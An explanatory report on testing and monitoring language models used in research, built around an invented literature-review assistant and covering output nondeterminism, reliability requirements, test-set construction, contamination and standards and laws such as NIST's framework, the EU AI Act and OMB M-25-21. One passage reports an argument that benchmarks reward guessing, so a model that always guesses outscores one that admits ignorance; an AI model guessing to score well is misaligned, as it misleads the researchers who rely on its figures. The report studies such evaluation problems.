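# Testing and monitoring language models used in research: reliability from first evaluation to daily use

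## What is being tested, and what "reliable" means

A large language model is a trained network that turns input text into output text. Research organisations give these models to their staff to search literature, extract data from papers, write analysis code and work through results. Before staff depend on a model, someone has to establish that it does this work well enough. Someone also has to keep checking, because models and the software around them keep changing.

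The review assistant, an invented example, helps a research institute write literature reviews. It screens abstracts, marking each one as relevant or irrelevant to the review's question, and extracts figures such as sample sizes and effect estimates from the papers that pass.

### The model, the system and where it runs

An institute almost never uses a model by itself. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers, laws and standards in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" is often ambiguous. They propose a workable boundary for today's neural networks, in which a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the arrangement of computations that uses them), and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A research organisation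 does well to count the people who check the output as part of the system too, since they often decide whether a wrong figure reaches a dataset.

The system in the invented review assistant therefore includes the model, the written instructions that define relevance, the settings, a search tool, a program that converts PDF files into plain text, and two staff members who check a share of the extractions. If the converter drops minus signs from tables, the extracted effects point the wrong way, and a better model would not fix them. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) catalogues fifteen ways in which such applications go wrong and argues that they are failures of systems more than of models. One of them is truncation. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when an exchange exceeds that limit, the earliest part drops out with no sign of the loss in the output.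 If that part held the inclusion criteria, the assistant continues screening abstracts without them.

Many organisations use a model through an endpoint, the network address through which a provider serves it to customers. The provider owns the machines, chooses the software they run and can change either. The customer controls the instructions, some settings and, where the provider allows it, the version. A pinned version is a dated release that the customer names so that the provider does not substitute a newer one by default. Without a pin, the model behind a name can change between one week's screening and the next. Vinay cites work in which a change of version or settings broke behaviour that had been stable.

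An organisation can instead download a model whose developer has released the parameters and run it on its own machines. The parameters then stay the same until somebody replaces the file, and the organisation can freeze the surrounding software too. However, it has to pay for hardware and for staff who can run the model, and it can't use this approach for models that developers offer only through an endpoint.

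### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. Much of this variation is deliberate. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across the tokens. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature.

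Suppose the invented review assistant must next output either "include" or "exclude", which have scores of 2 and 1, ignoring all other tokens. At temperature 1, the chance of "include" is 73%, so the same abstract would be excluded on roughly one run in four. At temperature 0.5, the chance of "include" rises to 88%. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random.

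Setting the temperature to zero should make a model's output repeatable, but often it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which its engineers sent an openly available model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After such a split, the model computes every later token from a different preceding text, so small differences lead to larger ones.

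The cause is that computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the total of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model computes its scores from a vast number of such sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software picks an order of addition that suits the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens nearly tie for the highest score, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites evidence that this variation affects final answers as well as wording.

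The same batch of requests can give the same result every time, but an endpoint's customer cannot see or choose which other people's requests share the batch. An older explanation for varying outputs is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found this mostly irrelevant, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also calls it incomplete.

Moving the model in-house does not fix this by itself, because the usual serving software batches requests there too, but it does make a fix possible. When Thinking Machines Lab swapped in routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. These routines are slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds under the default software took 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang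 and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open serving program that has adopted such routines.

Even then, outputs are repeatable only on one set-up. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites findings that the type and number of processors, and the precision with which they store numbers, also change a model's outputs and accuracy. A repeatable output can still be wrong, as when a tool reads 0.25 as 0.52 on every run.

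### From first use to retirement

An organisation first decides what a system will be used for. In the invented example, the institute decides that the review assistant will screen abstracts but not write conclusions. It then tests the system on tasks with known answers and releases it, perhaps to one team before the rest. Once staff are using the system for real reviews, changes such as a new model version, a reworded instruction or a different PDF converter repeatedly interrupt its operation, and after each change part of the system has to be tested again. The institute retires the system when the provider withdraws the model or something better replaces it, and then has to decide what records to keep. *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes testing and evaluation as continuing throughout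 this lifecycle, so that an organisation can correct course midway.

The terms evaluation, testing and monitoring overlap in ordinary use. Evaluation, the broadest, means assessing something against stated criteria. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* allows for doing this with or without running the system, so reading a provider's documentation to see whether a model suits a task is evaluation. Testing means running the system on tasks chosen beforehand, usually a test set, which is a fixed collection of tasks with answers that experts have agreed to treat as correct. Monitoring is measurement during deployment, which *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines as beginning once a system is at least partly in operation.

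Results from each help with the others. If testing shows that the invented review assistant makes mistakes on tables that span two pages, the people who monitor it know to sample such tables more heavily. If monitoring shows that the assistant keeps receiving papers in Portuguese, which nobody had expected, those papers should be added to the test set before the next version is released.

### Reliability and average accuracy

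*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the NIST framework, takes its definition of reliability from an international standard. A system is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". NIST is revising the framework, but the definition is a good one to work with, mostly because an organisation has to make several decisions to apply it.

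For the invented review assistant, "as required" might mean missing at most one relevant abstract in fifty. The time interval might be the four months a review takes. The conditions might be English-language papers in clinical psychology, one pinned version, and a person who checks every extracted effect estimate.

A language model will misjudge some abstracts, so if "without failure" meant without any misjudgement, no system of this kind would be reliable. We therefore define failure at the level where it does damage, which is the review as a whole. The review fails if it loses more than one relevant abstract in fifty, and the requirement allows for errors within that limit.

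Accuracy is a narrower concept, which the same chapter defines as the closeness of results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. People usually report it as an average, the share of a test set that the tool got right. The average does not show which tasks the tool got wrong, or whether it would get the same ones wrong tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main complaint against accuracy scores, and measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety alongside them.

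Two more invented tools each extract the sample size from 1,000 papers and get 900 right. The first fails only on scanned papers, and it fails on all 100 of them. The second fails on one paper in ten at random. An institute that knows about the first tool's problem can give the scans to a person and use the other 900 results as they are. With the second tool, nobody knows in advance which papers it will get wrong. A person who checks 100 of its results at random will catch about 10 of the 100 errors. Catching all of them requires reading all 1,000 papers, so the tool saves little work.

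Running a tool twice can expose random errors but not fixed ones. If the errors on the two runs are independent, exactly one run will be wrong on about 180 papers (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000), and both will be wrong on only about 10. The runs disagree on those 180 papers, so a person who reads them can remove most of the errors. The scan-blind tool gives the same wrong answers both times, so a second run reveals none of its errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the same research as Rabanser and colleagues, is therefore probably too strong when it concludes that a model failing unpredictably on different tasks each run cannot be deployed reliably.

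The predictable tool is better only for people who know when it fails. If nobody has noticed that it fails on scans, and the scanned papers are mostly the older ones, it will garble the older evidence and leave the newer evidence intact. This can bias the review's conclusion, which scattered errors are less likely to do. The tool's 90% score also depends on the share of papers that are scans. On a topic where 40% are scans, its score drops to 60%, while the erratic tool's score stays the same. This is why the "given conditions" in the definition matter, and why a score from someone else's test set may not hold for a different set of papers. Real tools tend to mix the two patterns, always failing on some papers and occasionally on others.

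Averages also mislead when many results must all be right. If a pooled analysis draws on 40 studies and the erratic tool extracts one figure from each, the chance that all 40 are correct is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is only 67%. The Princeton comment makes the related point that 90% may be good enough for a tool that assists a person but inadequate for one that works alone.

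### What is particular to research

A wrong answer in a casual chat mostly affects the person who reads it, but in research it can go into a dataset, then a pooled estimate, and then a published paper that other groups build on. By then, there may be no sign that the number came from a model. Correcting it means finding every place it was used, which is possible only if somebody recorded where it came from.

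The people best placed to catch the error are usually experts in their own field but not in the tool. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* notes that end users range from AI specialists to people using a technology for the first time. A researcher can be an authority on the subject and a beginner with the software. An epidemiologist will notice an absurd odds ratio but may not know that the software cut off the last third of a long PDF, or that a second run could have given a different figure. Expertise protects against errors that look wrong, but a sample size of 240 in place of 204 looks plausible. Vinay adds that fluent, confident text discourages checking.

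*AI RMF 1.0* lists reproducibility among the concerns that are new or greater with AI than with ordinary software. Other researchers should be able to repeat the steps behind a published result, but nobody can promise them identical output from a hosted endpoint, because batches vary and the provider may have withdrawn the pinned version by then. The institute can still keep the version name, instructions, settings, date and every output, so that others can inspect what happened even if they can't reproduce it. It can also check whether a rerun leads to the same finding, which for most research purposes matters more than getting the same text. For the invented review assistant, this means running it again on the same abstracts and checking whether it selects the same studies and leads to the same pooled estimate within a stated margin, even if the wording differs.

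## What standards and laws ask organisations to do

Records of versions, settings and outputs are useful only if somebody is responsible for keeping and acting on them. Standards bodies and governments have written several documents on how to organise this work, and most describe much the same process. The documents differ mainly in whom they cover and whether anybody can enforce them.

### The process on paper

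The process starts with an inventory, a list of every AI system in use. Each entry lists the system's owner, who is responsible for it and can take it out of use. In the invented example, the entry for the review assistant lists the head of the reviews team as its owner. It also records the pinned version, the date of the current instructions, the PDF converter and the permitted use, which is screening and extraction for English-language papers in clinical psychology.

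The entry should state the permitted use because test results may not hold for other uses. In a 2026 policy, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told its component agencies to share their AI models. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), expects components to adopt models that others tested and reviewed for a different mission. Bowman is concerned about civil liberties, but a model that is accurate for one mission can also be inaccurate for another.

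The owner then needs evidence at each stage. Before release, a test report compares the results with the requirement, such as missing at most one relevant abstract in fifty. During use, regular checks provide the evidence. When somebody changes the model, the instructions or the converter, the team records what changed, who approved it and which tests it repeated. A periodic review can catch unrecorded changes, such as economists starting to use the assistant for their own papers. When the organisation retires the system, the owner notes which reviews relied on it and where their records are.

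### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which supplied the definition of reliability used above, is voluntary. NIST calls it a living document, and in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it. None of these changes concerns testing or monitoring.

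NIST divides the work into four functions. Govern covers the organisation as a whole: its policies and inventory, who is responsible for what, how often it reviews its monitoring, and how it safely retires systems. Map covers one system in its setting, including what the system is for, the limits of its knowledge, and how people will oversee its output.

Most testing falls under Measure. The organisation chooses metrics, demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable under conditions similar to real use, records where the results may not carry over, and monitors the system in production. It also evaluates whether these metrics and processes work. Under Manage, it acts on the results by deciding whether to go ahead, keeping a way to switch the system off, and planning for monitoring, incidents and changes.

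For the invented review assistant, the institute would note under Map that some papers arrive as scans, test these separately under Measure, and decide under Manage whether a person should read the scans instead. NIST sets no pass mark, so the institute has to set the limit of one missed abstract in fifty itself.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is also voluntary, but an organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies, and a customer can make the certificate a condition of a contract. Like ISO 9001 for quality, ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so its requirements concern how an organisation runs itself. The organisation has to decide what to monitor and measure, how and when, and keep evidence of the results. It also has to audit itself at planned intervals, report the findings to senior managers and correct any problems.

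An annex to the standard lists controls, including event logs, monitoring in operation and documented criteria for verifying and validating AI systems. An organisation may leave out a control if it records why. A buyer can therefore learn from a certificate that a supplier has a method for testing its extraction tool, but not how often the tool misreads a table.

### NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations

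Neither document explains how to run a test. NIST's draft AI 800-2 does so for automated benchmark evaluations, in which a program gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's main audience is technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including organisations that only use such systems.

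The draft divides an evaluation into three stages. Evaluators first define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that measure it. They then design a protocol, choosing settings such as the number of attempts at each task based on cost and on whether the results will hold outside the test. They run it, track the results and look for bugs in the evaluation itself. Finally, they analyse the results statistically, publish enough detail for others to examine them, and qualify their claims. Here the draft recommends that evaluators consider reporting results for individual tasks as well as averages, which would show the institute whether its assistant's errors cluster on scans.

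NIST released this initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. Following it is voluntary. NIST plans to update it, so an organisation that follows it should record which version it used. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, already lists the draft among the sources to consult on evaluating AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

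NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. In its comment on the draft, Princeton University says that NIST concentrates on what a model can do, and asks it to make reliability a separate objective. A research institute is also unlikely to find a public benchmark that matches its own reviews, so a later NIST draft, AI 200-2, may be more useful to it. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes AI 200-2 as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. Comments on that draft closed on October 6, 2026.

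### The EU AI Act and a university

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law and requires providers to monitor only their high-risk AI systems. Providers are the organisations that develop an AI system and market it or put it into service under their own name. Some high-risk systems are products or parts of products, such as medical devices, that already come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruiting staff or deciding university admissions.

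The European Union's Article 72, *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires providers to set up a documented monitoring system in proportion to the risks. They must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of this data may come from the organisations that use the AI system.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates from which the main rules for high-risk systems apply. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Commission must issue guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by September 2, 2027.

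However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of regulation, gives August 2, 2026 as the date the monitoring duty began to apply to some Annex I systems. The wording allows this because Article 72 is not in the chapter that the Union postponed. But the postponed chapter contains the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is hard to see whom the duty could bind before that rule applies. A company that makes such products needs legal advice on this, but an institute that only screens abstracts does not, because literature review is on neither list.

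Article 2 of the 2024 Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The hypothetical review assistant, built in-house for research, is probably exempt as a system, but the commercial model inside it is not. A general chatbot that a university licenses for all its staff is not exempt either, even when a scientist uses it for research.

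The Act therefore requires almost no testing of research tools by a European university. The university must take measures to support its staff's understanding of the AI systems they use. Before the July amendment, it had to ensure that understanding. If its admissions office uses AI to rank applicants, then from December 2027 the university must also follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. NIST's and ISO's documents remain optional for the literature tool unless a funder, journal or contract requires them.

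### US federal rules and a national laboratory

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. Officials usually cite this memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) as M-25-21. It binds the agencies but creates no rights or obligations for the public.

Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to services, or health and safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk.

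An agency that cannot inspect the model must test it another way, such as by querying it and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Vought also encourages agencies to make sure that vendors do not train on the test data, which is harder to verify once the vendor has a copy.

After release, the agency must monitor the system for unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system or its data, and changes in how people use it. In the impact assessment, the agency must explain how it will reassess the system after a significant modification, including any update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, unless the system has a waiver or is a small, certified pilot. Agencies have to monitor their systems even though best practices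 for monitoring are still nascent, according to Rao and colleagues.

The memorandum does not govern the use of AI for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop an AI application for an agency. Its definition of an agency also excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. These laboratories still have reason to check their contracts, because the memorandum covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf.

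A laboratory run directly by the government can use a review assistant for research without following these rules, but it must follow them if it uses an AI system to shortlist job applicants. It is less clear whether the research exclusion applies when an agency commissions a literature review to set a food safety limit and the assistant's output becomes a principal basis for that limit, so relying on the exclusion would be risky.

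OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets two further rules that can apply to a federal laboratory. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. They must also give users a way to report outputs that violate these principles.

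The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, but relying on its output in a decision or circulating the output to others may. If it does, the laboratory can delete the material, including logs, only under an approved schedule, even after retiring the system.

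### Medicines regulators and a drug company

Drug companies have to prove more, because regulators rely on their evidence when approving medicines. In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations legally binds companies that keep electronic records under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. They must validate the computer systems that handle those records, to ensure accuracy, reliability and consistent performance, and keep time-stamped audit trails. The rule dates from 1997 and was not written for language models, but it still applies to a company that uses one to produce such records.

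In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI that produces information to support decisions about drugs. Under this draft, a company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model's output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Next, the company plans how to show that the output is credible enough for that role, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate.

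Suppose a company used the invented review assistant to extract counts of side effects for a safety submission. If two people also extracted every count independently, the assistant would have little influence, and modest testing might be enough. If its counts went straight into the analysis, the company would need much stronger evidence. The draft does not cover drug discovery, so it would not apply to a chemist searching the literature for new targets.

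Neither draft nor final FDA guidance binds companies, but a company that departs from it may have to persuade the agency that its own approach is sound. The 2025 guidance was a draft for comment, so a company should check for a later version before planning its tests.

In its 2024 reflection paper, which is also non-binding, the European Medicines Agency expects companies to freeze and document their models before opening the data used to test a late-stage trial's hypotheses. A company could not meet that expectation with a model endpoint that is not pinned to a specific version.

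### Outdated rules and compliance on paper

Critics object that standards go out of date faster than committees can write them. Some evidence supports this. The European Union cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason complying with the AI Act has been harder than expected. M-25-21 replaced an OMB memorandum that was about a year old.

NIST tries to keep its guidance current by publishing drafts early and revising them, and OMB's memorandum on procurement expires after two years unless the director extends it. A better answer to the concern that standards go out of date is that processes age more slowly than tests. A benchmark can become too easy within a year, but the advice to test a system before release and again after a change applies to any model.

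General rules last longer, but they are easier to satisfy on paper. An organisation can fill in an inventory, sign an assessment and schedule a review without learning whether its system works. According to a report covered in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026), the US tax authority, the IRS, had hundreds of uses for AI by September 2026 and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. Human oversight can also exist only on paper if nobody has time for it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the judgement in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

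Waivers are another weak point. The new DHS policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman told Wilkinson. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy. Under M-25-21, a waiver for high-impact AI needs a written risk assessment for the specific system, a yearly renewal, a report to OMB and a public summary.

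Paperwork can make such gaps visible. An auditor can find an unassessed system much more easily with a list of systems to check, and can ask the person who signed an assessment to explain it. But this depends on somebody looking, and on there being a standard for the evidence to meet. According to Princeton University, before an aircraft system enters service, it must meet reliability targets matched to the consequences of failure. NIST and ISO set no such targets for a literature tool, so an institute that wants meaningful test reports has to set its own before testing starts.

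## Setting requirements and building a test set from real research tasks

A testable requirement must cover one task and one kind of error, and set the highest rate of that error the organisation will accept. The invented review assistant illustrates how to set one, using numbers that stay the same from here on. Of every 1,000 abstracts a literature search returns, 50 are relevant. The assistant passes 150 to human readers and excludes the other 850, which nobody normally reads. It must find at least 95% of the relevant abstracts. It also extracts figures from the papers the readers keep, and gets about 3% of the values wrong.

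### From a use to a requirement

The institute lists each task, the errors that would matter, what each would cost and who would be likely to notice it. Only then does it choose a limit. For the invented assistant, the list might look like this:

| Task | Error | Cost | Who could catch it | Worst acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Excludes a relevant abstract | The review loses a study | Almost nobody | 5% of relevant abstracts |
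| Screening | Passes an irrelevant abstract | A minute of reading | The reader, at once | 200 of every 1,000 abstracts passed in total |
| Extraction | Wrong effect estimate | A biased pooled result | A person who checks every estimate against the paper | 1% after the check |
| Extraction | Wrong average age of participants | A slip in a descriptive table | A person who checks some of the values | 5% |

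The two screening errors need separate limits because their consequences differ so much. A reader can discard an irrelevant abstract in a minute, but nobody notices when a relevant study is wrongly excluded. The institute first set a limit of one missed abstract in fifty. It relaxed this to one in twenty because its reviewers also check the reference lists of the papers they keep and find some of the missed studies there. In a batch with 50 relevant abstracts, the assistant can now miss two.

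A single accuracy figure would be a bad requirement here. If the assistant screens 1,000 abstracts, 50 of them relevant, and passes 48 relevant ones and 102 irrelevant ones, it has judged 896 correctly, or 89.6%. A program that excluded every abstract would score 95% without finding any of the relevant ones.

For extraction, whether the error rate stays within the limit depends on the checker. If 3% of effect estimates are wrong and the checker catches four out of five errors, 0.6% remain wrong, which is within the limit. A hurried checker who catches only half leaves 1.5% wrong, which exceeds it. The institute should therefore write down how much time the checker gets, since the requirement depends on it.

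The research team should also set limits for groups of papers that the tool could get wrong for the same reason, such as scanned papers. It should fix all the limits before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, if a tool scores 92%, people who want to use it will find reasons to accept that score.

### Error rates in published evaluations

Published evaluations help an institute judge whether its limits are realistic. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Cao, Arora and colleagues compared otto-SR, a system they had built to carry out systematic reviews, with the usual practice of having two people work on each task. In screening, otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies and excluded 97.9% of the irrelevant ones. The human pairs found 81.7% and excluded 98.1%. At otto-SR's rates, a system screening the invented institute's 1,000 abstracts would find about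 48 of the 50 relevant ones and pass about 20 irrelevant ones.

In data extraction, otto-SR was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the people. Its error rate of nearly 7% is more than twice the 3% assumed for the invented assistant, so an institute shouldn't assume it will get 3%. The team evaluated its own tool, which is a reason to repeat the test elsewhere.

The same team used otto-SR to redo 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found a median of two eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed. If an institute builds its test set by treating its past reviewers' decisions as correct, it would count finds like these as errors.

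Models have done worse at citing sources. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 800 medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of statements, but nearly half of responses had at least one unsupported statement. A requirement for citations therefore has to state whether support is measured per statement or per response.

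Newer models have since replaced the ones in both evaluations. An institute can use the numbers as a guide to which errors to look for, but it can't use them to estimate how often its own system will make those errors.

### Sampling past work

The best source of test tasks is work the organisation has already done. The invented institute has kept the search results and PDF files from six finished reviews, so it can give the assistant the same material its staff worked through. It should draw tasks at random, because colleagues asked for good examples will mostly remember unusual papers or ones they enjoyed. It should also use the files as they arrived, with crooked scans and missing abstracts, so that the test covers the PDF converter.

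Random sampling wastes effort when the important cases are rare. A random sample of 600 abstracts would contain about 30 relevant ones, too few to measure precisely what share of relevant abstracts the model finds. The institute can instead sample the two groups separately, taking 200 relevant and 400 irrelevant abstracts. The number of tasks it needs depends on how sure it wants to be before release.

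The results then have to be converted back to the real mix of abstracts. Suppose the assistant passes 190 of the 200 relevant abstracts and 43 of the 400 irrelevant ones. Of the abstracts it passes in the test set, 82% are relevant. In a real batch of 1,000, it would pass about 47.5 relevant abstracts (95% of 50) and 102 irrelevant ones (10.75% of 950), so only 32% would be relevant. An institute that reported the 82% would badly underestimate how much its staff will have to read.

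The institute should also deliberately sample hard cases. For extraction, these include tables that run over two pages, effects reported only in a figure, papers with several treatment groups, and papers that correct an earlier version. The institute should label these tasks and report their results separately. If it mixes 50 very hard papers into the main sample without a label, the average result will not reflect performance on the papers that people actually review.

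Some tasks in the test set should have no answer. If a paper never reports the standard deviation that a reviewer wants, the correct output is "not reported", because a guessed value does more harm in a literature review than a blank cell. *EAIRA*, a set of slides from Argonne National Laboratory (Cappello, 2025), summarises an argument by OpenAI researchers that most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that outputs "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

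### Agreeing on the reference answers

The test is only as good as its reference answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Cappello notes that FutureHouse, a research organisation, examined the benchmark's text-only biology and chemistry questions and found that scientists would probably reject about 29% of the official answers. If those answers are wrong, a model that answered every question in this subset correctly would score about 71%.

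Two experts should answer every task without seeing each other's answers or the assistant's. An expert who has seen the assistant's answer tends to accept it in close cases, which makes the assistant look better than it is.

Raw agreement between the experts can be misleading. If two experts each mark 50 of 1,000 abstracts as relevant, including 40 in common, they agree on 98% of the abstracts but dispute 20 of the 60 that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which here is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.79. That is decent agreement, but 20 disputed abstracts are a lot when the assistant can miss only two.

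The experts then discuss each dispute, and a third person decides if they can't agree. They should also record the reason for each dispute. If half of the disputes concern whether a trial in teenagers counts as a trial in adults, the inclusion criteria are unclear, and no model could apply them consistently. The institute should rewrite the criteria and give the new wording to both the experts and the assistant. Where the evidence itself supports two answers, the institute can accept either or leave the task out of the score.

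The "diamond" part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, includes a question only if both experts agreed on its answer and at most one of three non-experts got it right. The first condition also suits an institute, but the second removes easy questions, and an institute needs to know how its assistant does on ordinary papers as well.

### Keeping the tasks from the people and the model

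The staff who write the assistant's instructions need examples, but they should see only part of the test set, perhaps a third. Each time they reword an instruction to fix an error, they fit the system a little more closely to the tasks they can see. The institute therefore needs tasks they have never seen to check whether the improvement carries over to other work. Somebody else should hold the rest of the test set, run it rarely, and report scores without showing the individual failures. When the institute has to look at the failures, it should move those tasks to the open part and replace them with new ones.

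A harder problem is contamination, where the test material was already in the model's training data. The invented institute published its six reviews, each with a list of the included studies. A model trained on them may pick the right abstracts from memory and then do worse on a new topic. Cappello reports this concern about a benchmark of 4,425 astronomy questions that a model wrote from 885 review articles published between 1963 and 2023. The tested models may have been trained on those articles, and Cappello concludes that evaluators need to keep renewing their questions.

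The simplest protection is to use unpublished work. An institute can hold back the screening decisions from a review in progress, or use papers that appeared after the model's training data ends. Mathematicians did something similar with First Proof, a set of research problems that, according to Anthropic (2026), some people had solved but told few others about. A test like this is no longer reliable once the answers circulate.

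The institute can also test extraction directly by changing some numbers in a copy of a published paper, such as a sample size from 204 to 318, and checking which number the assistant returns. If it returns 204, it did not get the number from the document.

A model with search tools can also look up the answers. *PRL-Bench* (2026), which tests models on frontier physics research, switched off all search tools so that models could not retrieve the papers its problems are based on. That works for a test of the model alone, but the invented review assistant normally uses a search tool, so without one the institute would be testing a different system. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that design experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories, lets the systems search the web but filters out the names of the benchmark and its tasks. An institute could block its own published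 reviews in the same way.

Testing a hosted model means sending the tasks to its provider. The institute should check that its contract forbids the provider from training on them, and should keep the reference answers on its own machines if the marking method allows.

### Argonne's four kinds of test

A fixed set of abstracts suits a tool with two narrow tasks. But many researchers use a model to think through a whole problem, from the first question to the final code, and a test set alone can't cover that. In February 2025, Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, published EAIRA, a method for evaluating models in this wider use that combines four kinds of test.

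Multiple-choice questions test a model's knowledge. A program can mark them instantly, but they are hard to write, since each wrong option has to be tempting without being arguably right. Models may also favour the first option. Argonne's researchers and their partners found that a model could write high-quality questions, but that human checking was the bottleneck. For the astronomy benchmark, people checked 200 of the 4,425 questions. Paying people to write questions is also expensive. According to Cappello, the GPQA team paid its writers between $95 and $150 an hour, mostly as bonuses for good work. Questions can also soon become too easy. The astronomy set appeared in July 2024, and by September 2025 Cappello thought that models were probably close to the top score.

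Open-response questions have no options to choose from, so they can test reasoning. They are easy to write but hard to mark, because two experts may score the same answer differently. EAIRA includes SciCode, which has 80 programming problems from the sciences that scientists divided into 338 steps. To solve a problem, a model must write a working function for each step and combine them. OpenAI's September 2024 model, o1-preview, solved 7.7% of the full problems. Evaluators can easily mark the answers by running the code, but many questions, including most in biology, don't have answers that can be run.

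*Evaluation of AI Model Scientific Skills* (Cappello, Getty and colleagues, 2026) describes a lab-style experiment in which a scientist works with a model on a real problem for several hours. The scientist brings the problem and drafts the requests. An AI specialist helps with the wording and, when a response is weak, asks the scientist to clarify. They record every exchange, and the scientist then writes an assessment. The specialist's help probably makes the results better than those an ordinary user would get alone.

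One of Argonne's five experiments concerned air flowing through a wind tunnel at close to the speed of sound, where a shock wave can form. The calculation needs upwinding, which takes account of the direction the flow comes from. In 2024, none of the four models tested proposed it unprompted. Their overall plans got two Cs, a D and an F on a subjective scale where a scientist with Google would get an A. A year later, the assessor compared an essay on the problem from newer models to the work of a good PhD student, but neither of the programs these models wrote would have handled the shock correctly. The essays were good enough that somebody outside the field might well have trusted the code.

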